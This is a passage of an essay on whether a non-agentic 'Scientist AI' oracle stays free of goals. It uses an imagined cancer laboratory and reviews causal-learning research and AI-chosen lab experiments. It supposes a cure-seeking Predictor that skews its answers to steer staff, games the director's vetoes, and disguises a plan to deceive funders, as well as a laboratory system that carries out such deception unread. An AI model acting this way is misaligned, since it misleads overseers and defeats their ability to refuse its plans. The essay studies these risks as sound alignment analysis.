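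We can tell the two apart by changing how the staff use the AI's answers. Suppose the staff will now run whichever test has the lowest probability, and the Predictor knows this. The honest Predictor still gives the gene test 0.30, so the staff will run the antibiotic test unless the director reverses the list before they see it. A Predictor that pursued cures would change its answer to suit what the staff will do with it, giving the gene test the lowest probability so that they run it.

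| What changes | Experiments | Predictor's answers to the old question |
|---|---|---|
| The director wants a patent | Different, aimed at the patent | Unchanged |
| Developers reward the Predictor for cures | Perhaps the same, until the director needs persuading | Whatever leads to a cure |
| Staff run the lowest-ranked test; honest Predictor | Worse, unless the director reverses the list | Unchanged |
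| Staff run the lowest-ranked test; cure-seeking Predictor | The same as before | Reversed |
| Nobody sees the list | Less well chosen, still aimed at a cure | Unchanged for an honest Predictor |
| A robot replaces the technicians | The same, unless the technicians would have refused | Unchanged for an honest Predictor |

These results come from reasoning about an imagined laboratory, and they assume that training produces the Predictor its developers wanted. They also show that a part of the laboratory can affect which experiments are run without being an agent. A less accurate Predictor would lead the laboratory to run different tests, and so would microscopes that went out of focus.

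The director's veto has a weakness similar to that of her records. *Discovering Agents* considers agents whose decisions a human can override, and finds that such an agent generally does better if it takes the overriding into account. A cure-seeking Predictor would therefore adapt its list to what the director tends to refuse. An honest one would give the same numbers the next day, whatever she had refused.

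Even an honest Predictor can take the director's reactions into account if the answer to a question depends on them. *Discovering Agents* examines an earlier proposal to make recommendation systems safer by having them maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the user's actual clicks. This was supposed to remove any incentive to change people's opinions. But if the model has learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and therefore the recommendations. In the laboratory, a test with spectacular pictures might make a cure more likely, because the director would be impressed and keep the project going. An honest Predictor would count that in the test's favour if it were asked which test was most likely to lead to a cure. It would have no reason to consider the director if it were asked only which theory the test would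 support.

### The argument about acting on an oracle's answers

The reversed list is a counterexample to a claim discussed in the online exchange that followed the 2025 proposal. One participant, replying to the objection that acting on an AI's suggestions makes it an agent, thought a stronger claim lay behind it, that either nobody acts on an oracle's answers or the oracle is as much an agent as any other system. The laboratory acts on the honest Predictor's answers just as it would act on the cure-seeking one's, but only the cure-seeking one is trying to bring about a particular outcome.

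One critic argued more convincingly that it is easy to build an agent out of an oracle by accident. This happens as soon as any consistent causal process leads from the oracle's answers to effects in the world, even without a feedback loop. On this view, it isn't clear that developers can easily choose not to create agents.

For the laboratory to count as one agent, somebody or something along the path from answers to effects has to select answers for their results. A consistent path isn't enough by itself. Weather forecasts reliably cause people to carry umbrellas, but forecasters don't predict rain in order to bring that about. In the laboratory, this selection happens when the director asks about cures and the scaffold puts the most promising test first. A designer could include both steps without thinking of them as giving the system a goal, because they are so ordinary. That supports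 the critic's warning about accidents, but not the claim that every use of an oracle makes an agent.

Another participant agreed that an oracle was probably fine if some random process connected its answers to reality, but pointed out that many people want to use the answers directly, for example by asking what code to put into a robot and then putting that code into the robot. The example of the actor and critic suggests that an oracle used this way could end up pushing the world in some direction, even if it was trained only for truth. The critic's only standard is accuracy, yet the pair still pursues reward. The question about the robot also contains a goal, because "what code should I use?" can't be answered until someone says what the robot is for.

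The clearest example is a chess-move classifier that becomes a player once somebody relabels its ratings as moves. The critic who proposed it added that one can also describe a language model as merely predicting the next piece of text. We therefore learn very little about a system from finding a description that makes it sound non-agentic.

Orseau and colleagues give a similar real example. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained a network that could play at a high level without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts the network's moves well. By this standard, the relabelled chess classifier is also an agent.

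Someone who wanted to lose, perhaps to encourage a child, could use the same classifier as someone who wanted to win, and play the move with the worst rating. The classifier would give both players the same ratings, so the goal is in the rule for using them. The person who chose what to rate also had a part in the goal, because "quality" already means usefulness for winning. The critic is right that the model doesn't change when it becomes a player. Inspecting the model alone therefore can't tell you whether the complete system has a goal, and one line of code can be enough to supply one.

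The same critic doubted that truth fully determines an oracle's answers. Several world models might fit all the data and still disagree on some questions. A superintelligent AI might be able to choose between them, and people couldn't detect it. The 2025 design would leave the AI no such choice if it averaged over these models exactly, but an approximate average could leave some. This worry is about the Predictor itself, so it would be just as serious if the laboratory never ran an experiment.

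Both sides eventually agreed that agency comes in degrees. A defender of the proposal described a spectrum of training methods, with the most agentic being to have a system take many actions a second for years and learn from a company's share price. The defender argued that this almost guarantees a powerful agent, because it selects for effects on the world. Reinforcement learning for today's language models is much lower on the spectrum. Training that scores only the output itself is at the bottom, and the defender argued that it makes a powerful agent much less likely.

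Another commenter accepted this but added that if a less agentic design needs more computing power to become equally useful, the extra power might bring back some of the agency. As an extreme case, the commenter imagined developers who avoided the usual training by drawing a neural network's settings at random until one set happened to perform well. Few people would think the result safer. Nobody in the exchange knew which effect would be larger, and the commenter thought it might take experiments to find out.

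### When no part has the goal

The laboratory is an easy case in one respect, because the director is already an agent. The participant who suggested that a model and the way it is used might together be an agent had a harder case in mind, in which neither is an agent on its own.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that a system can have a high degree of agency even though its components have much less. Their definition of agency, which starts from the one in *Discovering Agents*, requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They mainly discuss groups of language models that use software tools, while a human sets the task and approves some actions. When one model gives part of the task to another, it sets the other's goal, and the human's original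 instruction constrains each new goal less as the chain gets longer. They stress that none of this happens automatically, because designers have to build in what it depends on. Their case rests largely on analogies with psychology, neuroscience and other fields, so it makes system-level agency plausible but doesn't measure how often it arises.

The laboratory would fit their argument if the director wrote a standing order and retired. Every morning, the scaffold would query the Predictor for the test most likely to bring a cure closer, and a robot would run it. Although no single part has the goal of finding a cure, together they would keep working towards one and change course whenever the data changed. The goal would still have come from a person, as the thermostat's came from its designers, but that person would no longer be there to reconsider it.

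The claim that the laboratory as a whole is goal-directed is separate from the claim that the AI has goals, and different dangers depend on each. Suppose funders are about to close the laboratory, and the director asks the Predictor which actions of any kind would make a cure within ten years most likely. It estimates the probability of a cure at 0.10 if the laboratory runs the gene test and 0.14 if it hides last month's failed trial from the funders, because the laboratory would then stay open. The Predictor has no wish to deceive anyone or to survive, and its answer may simply be correct. But the laboratory as a whole has a reason to deceive people and protect itself, as many organisations do.

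The director can read that suggestion, see what it involves and reject it. She is protected because the AI describes plans accurately, including bad ones. If the Predictor itself wanted the cure, it could describe the same plan as a routine revision of the records, or overstate the chances of success of a test that gave it more control. She could still refuse, but she would no longer know what the plan involved. The danger that an AI will deceive the people in charge of it and resist their attempts to stop it therefore depends mainly on whether the AI component has goals, and it doesn't gain goals when people run its experiments.

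Under the standing order, nobody reads the list. If the robot could carry out any action and not just laboratory tests, the scaffold would select the deception because it had the higher number, and the robot would carry it out. A guardrail might block it if the rules covered misleading a funder and the AI recognised this as a case. Otherwise, the goal-directedness of the laboratory as a whole would be enough to cause the harm, even with an honest Predictor and no hidden goals in any part.

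## Learning from experiments that someone else performs

In the cancer laboratory, a technician switches off a gene and the AI only reads the results. One critic of Scientist AI thinks that an AI limited to conditional probabilities can't learn what causes what, however much data it has. In the critic's view, AIs learn new causal models through reinforcement learning because it lets them act. If that is right, leaving the experiments to people would severely limit the AI, and its designers would eventually have to let it act.

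The critic relies on a sound mathematical result about the limits of observation. But the critic also assumes that only whoever makes an intervention can learn from it, and the mathematics doesn't support that.

### What watching leaves open

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in dividing causal questions into three layers. The lowest layer is about seeing, such as what you can infer about a disease from a symptom. The next is about doing, such as whether your headache will go away if you take aspirin. The highest is about imagining, such as whether a headache that went away after you took aspirin would have gone away without it.

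The causal hierarchy theorem applies to a world represented as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from some of the others and from unobserved background factors. The theorem shows that complete knowledge of one layer of the hierarchy almost never settles every question in the layer above. "Almost never" means that a set of mechanisms drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception.

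The theorem has no exceptions between seeing and doing. For any set of mechanisms, another set would produce the same observations but respond differently to some intervention. In most cases, Bareinboim and colleagues build the second set by letting one hidden factor control all the variables, much as a hidden magnet could move both coins in the earlier example. Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion with different mathematics in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. They prove that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a technical term for a negligible one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on the theorem by measuring how far one has to go beyond the observations to settle such a disagreement.

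The theorem limits what can be inferred from observations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since much of their field studies which assumptions make it possible. If you already know part of the causal diagram, you can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention that nobody has performed. They conclude that answering a question about interventions requires some knowledge about interventions, but they don't restrict how the learner acquires that knowledge.

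### Experiments without an experimenter

The number of experiments a learner needs is also known, at least for an idealised problem. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) considers N variables, any of which can be randomised. Randomising a variable means setting it by something like a coin toss, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. If the randomised variable still varies together with another variable, it must be influencing that other variable.

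Suppose eight genes have three-digit binary labels, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the four genes whose first digit is 1, the second randomises those whose second digit is 1, and the third randomises those whose third digit is 1. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone, which shows whether the randomised gene influences the other. All three experiments randomise gene 111, so seeing how it behaves undisturbed takes a fourth round of pure observation.

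Four experiments are therefore enough for eight genes, and the worst case requires all four. For N genes, the number is log₂(N) + 1, rounded down. A laboratory that can randomise only one gene at a time may need N − 1 experiments, which is 7 for eight genes. For 1,000 genes, the numbers are 10 with no limit on how many genes can be randomised together and 999 one at a time. A laboratory that can randomise at most four genes together needs 7 experiments for 16 genes, compared with 15 one at a time and 5 with no limit.

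Real tumours would take more work, because the proof assumes that no hidden factor influences several of the variables, that effects never feed back on their causes, that sample selection hasn't distorted the data, and that there are enough data to remove all statistical error. But the proof doesn't depend on who does the randomising. Eberhardt and colleagues treat each experiment as a question to an oracle that returns the correct result. A technician could print the schedule for the eight genes before the first test, carry it out without understanding it, and send the results to an AI that had no say in the experiments.

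Sometimes an experiment happens without anyone designing it. A clinic might have 100 doses of a new drug and 200 patients who want it. The staff, who may have no interest in research, draw names from a hat because that seems fair. Sicker patients are as likely to win as anyone else, so who gets the drug doesn't depend on their health. If 60 of the winners recover and only 40 of the others do, anyone who reads the results has good evidence that the drug helps.

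In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) list three ways to deal with hidden common causes: deliberate interventions, expert knowledge of which causal models are plausible, and such accidents, which researchers call quasi-experiments or natural experiments. They agree with the critics that more of the same observations isn't enough. But a lottery provides interventions even though nobody involved is trying to learn anything. Natural experiments cover only what people or nature happen to assign by chance, and clinics don't assign gene deletions by lottery.

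### Causes in conditional probabilities

The critic's point about conditional probabilities fails once the data include interventions. In the earlier example, X and Y are coins that agree on 90% of throws, either because X causes Y or because Y causes X. Suppose each entry in the data also records whether somebody observed X's value or set it at random.

| Probability | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
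|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1 \| X=1, found) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y=1 \| X=1, set by chance) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both rows are ordinary conditional probabilities, the kind a Predictor learns. The second row equals P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), so a system that learned it accurately would also learn which coin is the cause. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses a similar label, called a domain indicator, to mark which intervention has taken place.

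Scientific papers are full of entries like those in the second row. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that reading a paper instead of writing it doesn't turn its experimental data into mere observations. They were answering Pearl, who had argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can't get beyond the layer of seeing. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers out of reach for systems that learn only associations. He may be right about systems whose data contain no interventions and no causal explanations. A system that reads laboratory records does have interventions in its data, although it depends on the label "set by chance" being true.

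### When the technician picks the samples

Suppose X=1 now means the technician has switched off a gene in a sample of cells, and Y=1 means the cells respond to a drug. As with the coins, setting X to 1 gives Y=1 in 90% of cases if X causes Y, and in 50% if it doesn't. In fact, the gene has no effect on the response. Half the samples are in good condition and respond 90% of the time, while the rest are in poor condition and respond 10% of the time.

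The AI asks for ten trials with X=1. The technician would like the experiment to work and doesn't want to waste a careful procedure on dying cells, so he uses ten samples in good condition. Nine respond.

The AI assumes that he picked the samples at random. If X causes Y, the probability of these results, in the order they came, is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0387. If X has no effect, it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The first is almost 40 times the second, so an AI that started with a probability of 50% for each theory will give about 97.5% to the false theory that X causes Y. Ten more trials with the same results would raise that to 99.9%. If he had picked at random, about five of the ten samples would have responded, and five responses would have lowered the false theory's probability to 0.6%.

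A comparison group doesn't help if the technician also picks the samples for it. Suppose he leaves the gene on in ten samples, all in poor condition, and one responds. X and Y now agree in 18 of 20 samples, or 90%, the same rate as when nobody intervenes. The data are therefore worth no more than observations, even though the technician handled every sample.

An AI could allow for this possibility. Say it starts by giving a 10% probability to a third theory, that the gene has no effect and the technician picks good samples, and splits the rest equally between the other two. After the ten trials, it gives 80% to the theory that X causes Y and 18% to the third theory. These two theories predict the same results, so a thousand more trials of the same kind wouldn't change the ratio between them. To tell them apart, the AI needs other information, such as the condition of each sample. Suppose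 the technician treats most of the good samples and a few of the poor ones, and records the condition of each one.

| Samples that respond | Gene switched off | Gene left on |
|---|---|---|
| Good condition | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Poor condition | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All samples | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

The gene appears to have a large effect in the bottom row. It has none in the other two rows, where good samples respond 90% of the time and poor ones 10%, with or without the gene. Comparing samples of the same quality works only if he has noted every difference that influenced his choice and also affects the response. Randomising makes such notes unnecessary. Eberhardt and colleagues trace the method to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1930s, and their own results assume that no such selection has occurred.

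The technician's choice misleads the AI because it depended on relevant information the AI lacked. The AI revises its probabilities according to how likely the result was under each theory, given the experiment. Who chose the experiment doesn't matter if the choice depended only on information the AI also has. So the director can pick a test from the AI's own list, or a technician can follow a random list, without misleading it. A robot that avoided dying cells would cause the same error as the technician who avoided them.

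A technician may have more discretion than anyone intended, and may use it for a goal of his own, so running experiments can involve more choice than described earlier. In that case, the technician's agency makes the AI's world model worse.

### Yoked learners

By the same reasoning, an ideal learner would learn as much from someone else's experiment as from its own, as long as it knew how the experiment was done. Animals, people and neural networks aren't ideal learners. To measure how much they lose by not choosing, researchers compare a learner that makes choices with a yoked learner, which receives the results of those choices but makes none itself.

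*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a classic experiment in which Held and Hein (1963) linked pairs of kittens so that both received the same visual input, but only one controlled the movements that produced it. Only that kitten developed adequate vision. A kitten has to learn how its own movements change what it sees, and the passive kitten could never connect the two. Someone who wants to know whether a gene affects a tumour has less need for that kind of knowledge.

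Studies of people are closer to the laboratory's problem. In *Learning Causal Structure*, Lagnado and Sloman (2002) asked people to work out a simple causal chain. Those who only observed it treated the possible causes as independent and systematically chose the wrong model. *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) reports four later studies that again compared observing with intervening. People who intervened chose the correct model more often, and the second and third studies ruled out the explanation that they did so only because they had received more informative data.

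Part of the benefit may come from timing. Somebody who presses a switch and then sees a light come on knows which happened first. A laboratory record that includes times and actions could give the AI the same information. Sobel and Sommerville (2010) describe a related advantage. Adults learn causal relations better by watching the effects of their own actions than by seeing the same data without knowing which actions produced them, and four-year-olds show a similar pattern. Here too, the observers lack information that the AI would normally have.

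Sobel and Kushnir, in *The importance of decision making in causal learning from interventions*, separated choosing an intervention from carrying it out. In their first experiment, people learned causal models better from interventions they had generated than from data that another learner had generated. In the second, people also learned better from interventions they had generated than from ones they made on instruction. Deciding what to try made a difference, and carrying out the intervention evidently wasn't enough on its own.

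The evidence from children is less clear. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children from the age of 6 or 7 could use their own interventions to identify a causal chain. In a second experiment, children who neither chose nor carried out the interventions did no worse. But the two groups seemed to learn differently. Among children who chose for themselves, those who chose more informative interventions drew better conclusions, while the quality of the interventions made no difference to how well the other children did.

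If choosing the experiments is what helps a learner, then the AI in the 2025 design isn't a yoked learner, because it makes that choice. The AI in Bengio's revised essay is a yoked learner, because it only reads about other people's experiments. The technicians in the 2025 design are closer to the people in Sobel and Kushnir's second experiment, since they carry out interventions they didn't choose. They may well understand the tumours less than if they had planned the tests themselves.

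### A passive player

Ostrovski and colleagues ran an equivalent of the kitten experiment with game-playing AIs. In each of 57 Atari video games, an active agent made 200 million moves and learned from its play. A passive agent of the same design, with different random starting settings, trained on the same moves in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been good enough for the active one. After 100 million moves, the two agents ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of situations, on average.

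Starting from a copy of the trained active agent didn't help. The researchers stopped training the original, let it keep playing, and trained the copy on those games. The copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games, even though it started out playing exactly like the agent that produced its data.

Their explanation is that a good player rarely makes bad moves, so its games contain little evidence about them. The passive agent has to guess the value of those moves and sometimes guesses far too high. When it gets to play, it chooses the moves it has overrated. An active agent with the same mistaken guess would try the move, lose points and revise its estimate. Two further results support this explanation. The passive agent did relatively better when the active one made more random moves. It also did much better when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and the gap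 disappeared when half did.

The copy failed mainly at acting. In one version, the researchers trained it only to predict how many points would follow when the active agent played. Its predictions were accurate for typical moves, but its errors on rare ones were enough to ruin its play. The experiments used small neural networks that learned each game from scratch, and neural networks have improved enormously since 2021, so we can infer little about a large model today from the size of the effect.

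The mechanism could still affect a Predictor that learns from published science. The Predictor might be accurate about the kinds of experiment that scientists usually run and very wrong about the kinds they avoid. A director who asks for the test most likely to lead to a cure might then choose the one whose chances the Predictor overestimates most. Bengio and colleagues' design has some protection against this, because an AI that considers several theories should be uncertain where there is little data, whereas the Atari agents had a single estimate for each move.

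The experiment loop also gives the AI something like data from its own play. If it overestimates the value of an unusual test and the laboratory runs it, the result will correct the estimate, even though the AI didn't run the test itself. The active Atari agent didn't physically move anything either. It selected a button, and the game program carried out the action.

### Learning to experiment by reading

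Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an AI could learn how to do experiments from experiments that someone else performed. They built small systems of five variables, A to E, connected differently each time. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trained only by imitating records of the expert's actions. D never affected E in the training examples, even indirectly.

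Then the researchers let the learner act in new systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the connection and used it to raise E, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had previously given the highest value. So it had learned a method that worked on a causal link absent from its training data, which is hard to reconcile with the view that passive systems only recite the causal claims in their data.

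A harder version had ten variables. Only five mattered in each round, and a cue marked which ones. The learner ran the right experiments even for combinations it had never seen an expert test. The method also worked on a task with images, where the learner had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. It learned this task better when it also had to predict short explanations of what each experiment had shown.

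Explanations could even make up for badly confounded data. In one set of examples, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Learners trained with explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained with explanations about texture chose by texture. This supports the argument, made in reply to the critics, that human reports can supply causal knowledge. It also means that a learner in this position will follow whichever explanation people give it, including a wrong one.

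The last test used Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, it could find the relevant feature even when none of the examples had involved that feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Later language models are much more capable, but many of them have also had reinforcement learning, so their success at designing experiments is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from reading alone.

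The learner had to intervene in each new system, or get the results of interventions on it. A follow-up experiment confirmed that watching wasn't enough. The critics are right that reading about old tumours won't reveal a new causal link that nobody has tested. But the learner could just as well have printed "set D to 2" for a person to carry out.

Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies than passive training. Their systems were also tiny, with few possible experiments and no feedback loops. The expert whose records the learner imitated was pursuing a goal, and the learner came to pursue goals in new situations too. An AI can therefore pick up goal-directed behaviour without ever acting during training, which is a difficulty for Scientist AI. If anything protects Scientist AI from this, it is that its training rewards explaining the records rather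 than imitating the people in them.

### What capable agents must contain

Two theorems might seem to show that world models and agency can't be separated. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals. They prove that seeing how such an agent responds to different goals is enough to work out how its environment behaves.

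The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent goes for the one it is more likely to achieve, so each choice reveals which of two events is more probable. With enough choices one can estimate the probability P that a given action leads to a given result. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. Take a result that happens half the time, so P = 0.5. If the agent is perfect (δ = 0) at goals with up to 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.1, and with 201 steps by at most 0.05. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one still gives an error of at most 0.1 if it can handle 101 steps. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are different, since nobody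 can recover anything about the environment from how they behave.

The theorem implies that a capable agent has a world model, but not that anything with a world model is an agent. A map isn't an agent, even if it contains every street that a good taxi driver knows. The theorem also doesn't imply that a learner has to act to get a world model, because it describes what a capable agent's behaviour contains, however the agent was trained. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for passive oracles, including Bengio's, and describe such oracles as essentially world models. They also note that an accurate world model is enough to work out good plans for any well-defined objective, which is a good reason to worry about who gets to supply the objective.

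Richens and Everitt prove that a system that keeps making good decisions after many different interventions on its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge those patients' risks without experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

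Richens and Everitt call these systems agents, but their proof covers tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the surroundings, such as classification and other kinds of prediction. The theorem would therefore apply to a Predictor that only estimated risks, as long as it stayed accurate when conditions changed. This helps Bengio more than his critics, because it means that even a pure predictor would need to learn causes to stay accurate in this way. But Richens and Everitt say that if the training data are compatible with several causal models, no training method will find the right one without further assumptions.

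Acting doesn't guarantee that an agent learns what causes what, either. Richens and colleagues describe an environment with two variables, X and Y, that change together. An agent that knows which values follow each of its actions can achieve every goal there as well as possible without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Finding out would require changing one of the variables separately.

### Variation, choice and goals

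"Learning needs an agent" could mean that learning needs variation from outside, well-chosen experiments, or a goal. The clinic's lottery provides the variation without anyone choosing an experiment or wanting to learn. The critics have a strong practical point about well-chosen experiments, which can save a great deal of work.

Suppose the laboratory wants the lowest dose of a drug that kills a tumour sample, in whole milligrams from 1 to 1,000. It knows that 1,000 works, and that every dose above the lowest effective one works too. A schedule fixed in advance must include all 999 smaller doses to guarantee finding the answer. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes at most 10 tests. A laboratory that lets its AI choose the experiments could therefore be far ahead of one whose AI must wait for whatever data turn up, as one critic of Scientist AI predicts.

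Choosing each test based on the last result reduces the number of tests needed, and someone other than the person running the tests can make those choices. A yoked learner that read the records of those 10 tests would also get the answer. It would be at a disadvantage only if it needed to answer a different question, such as how the drug affects healthy cells, because the tests weren't chosen for that purpose.

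An AI doesn't need much of a goal to choose experiments well. The rule "test the middle of what is left" is simple and doesn't favour any particular dose. In a more complicated laboratory, the AI would have to calculate information gain and so select tests based on their predicted results, but it could still be indifferent to whether the patients recover. Deciding which questions are worth asking takes a larger goal, which the director can supply. Lange and Kording argue that people build causal models in order to do things, and that acting on the world makes causes much easier to learn. They also list demonstrations and explanations among the ways people learn causes.

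Sometimes a goal gets in the way of learning. The technician wanted his experiment to work and the Atari player was playing for points, so both left gaps in the data where somebody else needed evidence. To accompany their theorem, Richens and colleagues trained systems on random actions in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 possible actions. Systems trained on longer records could achieve more complicated goals, and the researchers could recover more accurate world models from them. Random actions are easy to generate in such a world, but when each test takes a week and uses up a tumour sample, somebody or something has to choose which tests to run.

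## Laboratory studies in which AI chose the experiments

In several recent projects, an AI chose which experiments to run in a real laboratory. People carried out the experiments in some projects and robots did in others, so comparing them gives some idea of what changes when a person runs an experiment that an AI has chosen.

None of the projects tests Scientist AI. The projects use language models, or programs built around them, which the developers mostly call agents. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes an AI agent as a language-model system with a goal and the tools to pursue it. Studies of such systems can't show whether anyone could build a Predictor that has no goals.

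### Robin and a drug for blindness

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a system called Robin to find new uses for existing drugs. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe using the system to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

The team gave Robin the name of the disease. Robin reviewed 151 papers, considered ten mechanisms that might cause it, and chose to look for drugs that help certain cells at the back of the eye swallow debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 drugs, which a second language model ranked by comparing them in pairs. Scientists tested the top five on cells in a dish, and a compound called Y-27632 worked. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the treated cells had switched on and proposed more drugs, ten of which the scientists tested. The best was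 ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632 and is already approved in Japan for glaucoma.

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say that Robin made all the experiment choices and that people only did the physical work. But the paper mentions several smaller choices that people made. They decided how many drugs to take from the list. Robin had proposed giving the cells fragments of light-sensing cells to swallow, but the scientists used fluorescent beads because they had some available. When published studies gave several concentrations for a drug, the team used the highest. They also told Robin what kind of analysis to run on the results. Any of these choices could affect which drug appears to work best. For example, a drug might help cells swallow beads without helping them swallow real debris.

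People had also influenced the ranking before anyone tested a drug. Experts compared pairs of Robin's proposals, and another AI turned their preferences into instructions for the model that ranked the proposals. On average, 7.25 of that model's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. Given the same pair twice, the model made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. A director might gain more influence over an AI's experiments by shaping the ranking as well as picking from the finished list.

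The most useful human check came after the experiment. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, but a human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses favour the drug, but someone deciding whether to fund a clinical trial would want to know which number is right. The check required only the data, so the scientist could have done it just as well if a robot had run the experiment.

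The original version of Robin could use its tools in any order, but it nearly always used them in the same order, so its developers replaced that version with a fixed sequence of steps. The language models still chose the drugs, but ordinary code was enough to organise the cycle, much as the scaffold would in Scientist AI.

### Co-Scientist and its experts

Google's Co-Scientist uses several copies of the company's Gemini model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, suggest ideas or criticise the results. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues tested it on three biomedical problems in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), and experts took part in all three. For leukaemia, experts sifted the system's drug suggestions and tested some of them on cells. Humans therefore did at least some of the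 selecting and approving.

Google DeepMind gives a direct comparison between a human's choices and the AI's for liver fibrosis, a scarring disease. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, picked two existing drugs to test on human liver cells, and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped liver cells regenerate. This is encouraging, but five drugs is a very small sample. If two of the five drugs worked and the five were divided at random, with two going to Peltz and three to the AI, the AI would get both working drugs 30% of the time.

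The third problem didn't involve choosing a new experiment. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance, but hadn't yet published the answer. Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The first was the one his team had spent years trying to prove. An AI can apparently work out a good deal by reading about other people's experiments, as Bengio's non-experimental scientist would. But Penadés had already picked a question with an interesting answer, and the AI's explanation was worth believing largely because his team had done the experiments.

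### GPT-5 with human hands

Two OpenAI projects come closest to a controlled comparison. GPT-5, which the company released in August 2025, chose the experiments in both. Scientists carried them out in one project and robots did in the other.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the project with human scientists, a collaboration with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. The task was to improve cloning, in which biologists join a gene to a ring of DNA and put the ring into bacteria, which copy it. Many attempts fail, so the measure of success was the number of bacterial colonies that grew from a fixed amount of DNA.

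GPT-5 proposed eight to ten recipes per round to improve the joining step. The scientists ran them and counted the colonies, and the best results went into the next prompt. The best of the 44 recipes tested over five rounds made the joining step 2.6 times as efficient. It used two extra proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had combined in a laboratory method before. Adding either protein alone made the standard recipe worse, so a scientist who tested one change at a time would probably have rejected both.

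GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, all in a single round. The best one, which concentrated the cells first, made this step about 36 times as efficient. The two improvements together gave a 79-fold gain. Most of that gain came from the part of the project where GPT-5 received no feedback on its proposals.

OpenAI says that people intervened only by carrying out the protocols and uploading the data, but they also banned one class of ingredients in the prompt and postponed recipes that needed reagents the laboratory didn't have. When the scientists retested the eight best recipes more carefully, many had smaller effects than before. They had measured each recipe only once in the original rounds, so some had done well by luck, and GPT-5 had used those lucky results to choose later experiments.

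### GPT-5 with robots

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks's automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein outside living cells, from a mixture of DNA, cell contents and other chemicals. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. Robots combined them on plates with 384 small wells, kept the mixtures warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed.

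The laboratory ran six rounds over six months, with 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. Elsewhere the paper gives totals of over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest protein cost $422 per gram in ingredients, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

Robots were choosing and running experiments before modern AI agents existed, without a language model. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a paper about AI scientists, cites work by King and colleagues on a "Robot Scientist" that could independently identify the functions of yeast genes. Their 2009 machine, Adam, worked on a much narrower problem than Robin or Co-Scientist.

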